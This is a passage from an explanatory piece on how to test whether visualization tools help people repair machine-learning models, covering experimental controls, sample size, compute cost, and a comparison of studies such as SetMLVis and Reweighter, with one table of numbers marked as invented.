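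The researchers also need two comparisons without people: an automatic search that gets the same ten training runs, and a copy of the faulty model that trains for longer. They train every final version five times from different random starting weights, then measure it on test images that nobody used during the repairs. They choose the classifiers and the main measure of success in advance, so they can't pick the case with the best result afterwards. The participants haven't helped to design the tool, and they get time to learn it before they start.

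The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Faulty model | 72.0% |
| Same model, trained for longer | 73.0% |
| Automatic search | 74.0% |
| Person without the view | 75.0% |
| Person with the view | 75.6% |

Of the 3.6-point gain between the top and bottom rows, the view added 0.6 points. People without it scored one point higher than the automatic search, and the remaining two points needed neither a person nor a view. A paper that compared only the top and bottom rows would miss this breakdown. The researchers should also record how long each repair took, because a view that saves two hours may be worth having even if accuracy stays the same.

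The experiment needs many participants because the view helps some people more than others. If the benefit has a standard deviation of two points across people, just over 30 participants are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of one point. A study with four experts can find usability problems and may detect a very large effect, but it would usually miss a one-point benefit.

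The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Each of the 64 repairs needs ten training runs, plus five more for its final version, for a total of 960 runs, not counting the automatic methods. If each run takes ten minutes, the experiment takes about a week on one graphics card. If each takes 12 days, as training did for one of the best-known networks of 2013, the experiment takes more than 30 years. Researchers could use small networks, but the results might not apply to large ones.

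### Studies that come close

Several studies contain parts of this experiment:

| Tool | What the researchers compared | Result for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureInsight | Visual summaries and raw text | Better classifiers with the summaries |
| AnchorViz | The view and uncertainty sampling with keyword search | About the same accuracy |
| EXMOS | Three dashboards | Highest accuracy with the combined dashboard |
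| CNNPruner | A person's choice of filters and the software's | Better on buildings, almost the same overall |
| Reweighter | Two visual tools | Slightly higher accuracy with Reweighter |
| Sprite | A query language with and without views | Not measured |
| SetMLVis | Two visual tools | Not measured |

FeatureInsight provides some of the best evidence that the picture itself contributes to the gain. But none of the studies combines a condition without the picture, an automatic baseline, repeated training and an untouched test set.

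All four experts reached higher accuracy with Reweighter than with DataDebugger, by 0.3 to 0.9 points, and finished 42 to 67 minutes sooner. The accuracy differences amount to about 5 to 13 test images, so the time saved is more convincing. But both tools include a visualisation, so the comparison does not show whether the experts needed one. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by adding a third condition in which the experts checked a plain list of suspicious labels.

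Song and colleagues included a condition without views in their study of Sprite. The models were already more than 90% accurate, so participants were searching for fairly rare errors, a task where a good view could save a lot of time. But nobody retrained the models afterwards.

*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares SetMLVis, a tool that shows how the results of several object detectors overlap, with FiftyOne, an existing tool for inspecting images and predictions. People answered questions about the models with both tools. When asked which models were similar, 37.5% answered correctly with SetMLVis and nobody did with FiftyOne. When asked about errors that only one model made, 100% answered correctly with SetMLVis and 87.5% with FiftyOne. People also reported a lower workload with SetMLVis.

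The researchers used McNemar's test, a paired comparison also used for two classifiers, which considers only the pairs of answers in which one tool led to a correct answer and the other didn't. An exact version of the test would give the reported p-value of 0.004 if there were nine such pairs and all favoured SetMLVis, since 2 × (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.004. This is strong evidence for a small study, although the test treats answers from the same person as independent. The study shows that a better picture can help people understand how models differ, but nobody in it used that understanding to change a model.

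### The case for showing what is possible

Many designers of visual tools would say that a large controlled experiment is the wrong test for their work. In a design study, researchers examine a problem that experts face, build a tool for it, test it and reflect on what they learned. They want to find out what a view can do, so one convincing case may be enough. The CNNVis expert had given up on his network before he saw from the view why it wouldn't learn. That discovery is useful even if another expert would have found the fault with a histogram.

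Subramonyam and Hullman agree with much of this argument. They think it may be too early to expect results in this field to generalise, and they accept exploratory work. But they object to papers that use a few case studies to claim that a tool, or human knowledge in general, improves models. A practitioner deciding whether to spend a week learning a tool needs to know how often it helps and by how much, which can't be judged from a single success.

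Researchers can provide some of this information without running a large experiment. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend reporting how long people need to learn a tool, where they get confused or fail, and how the model performs before and after a change. They also recommend reporting the time and effort spent finding the published examples. Three successes in three attempts would be much better evidence than three in thirty, but papers rarely give the number of attempts. In one exception, the authors reported exploring many possible analyses before choosing which to publish, but didn't say whether they had needed to explore so many to find ones that worked.
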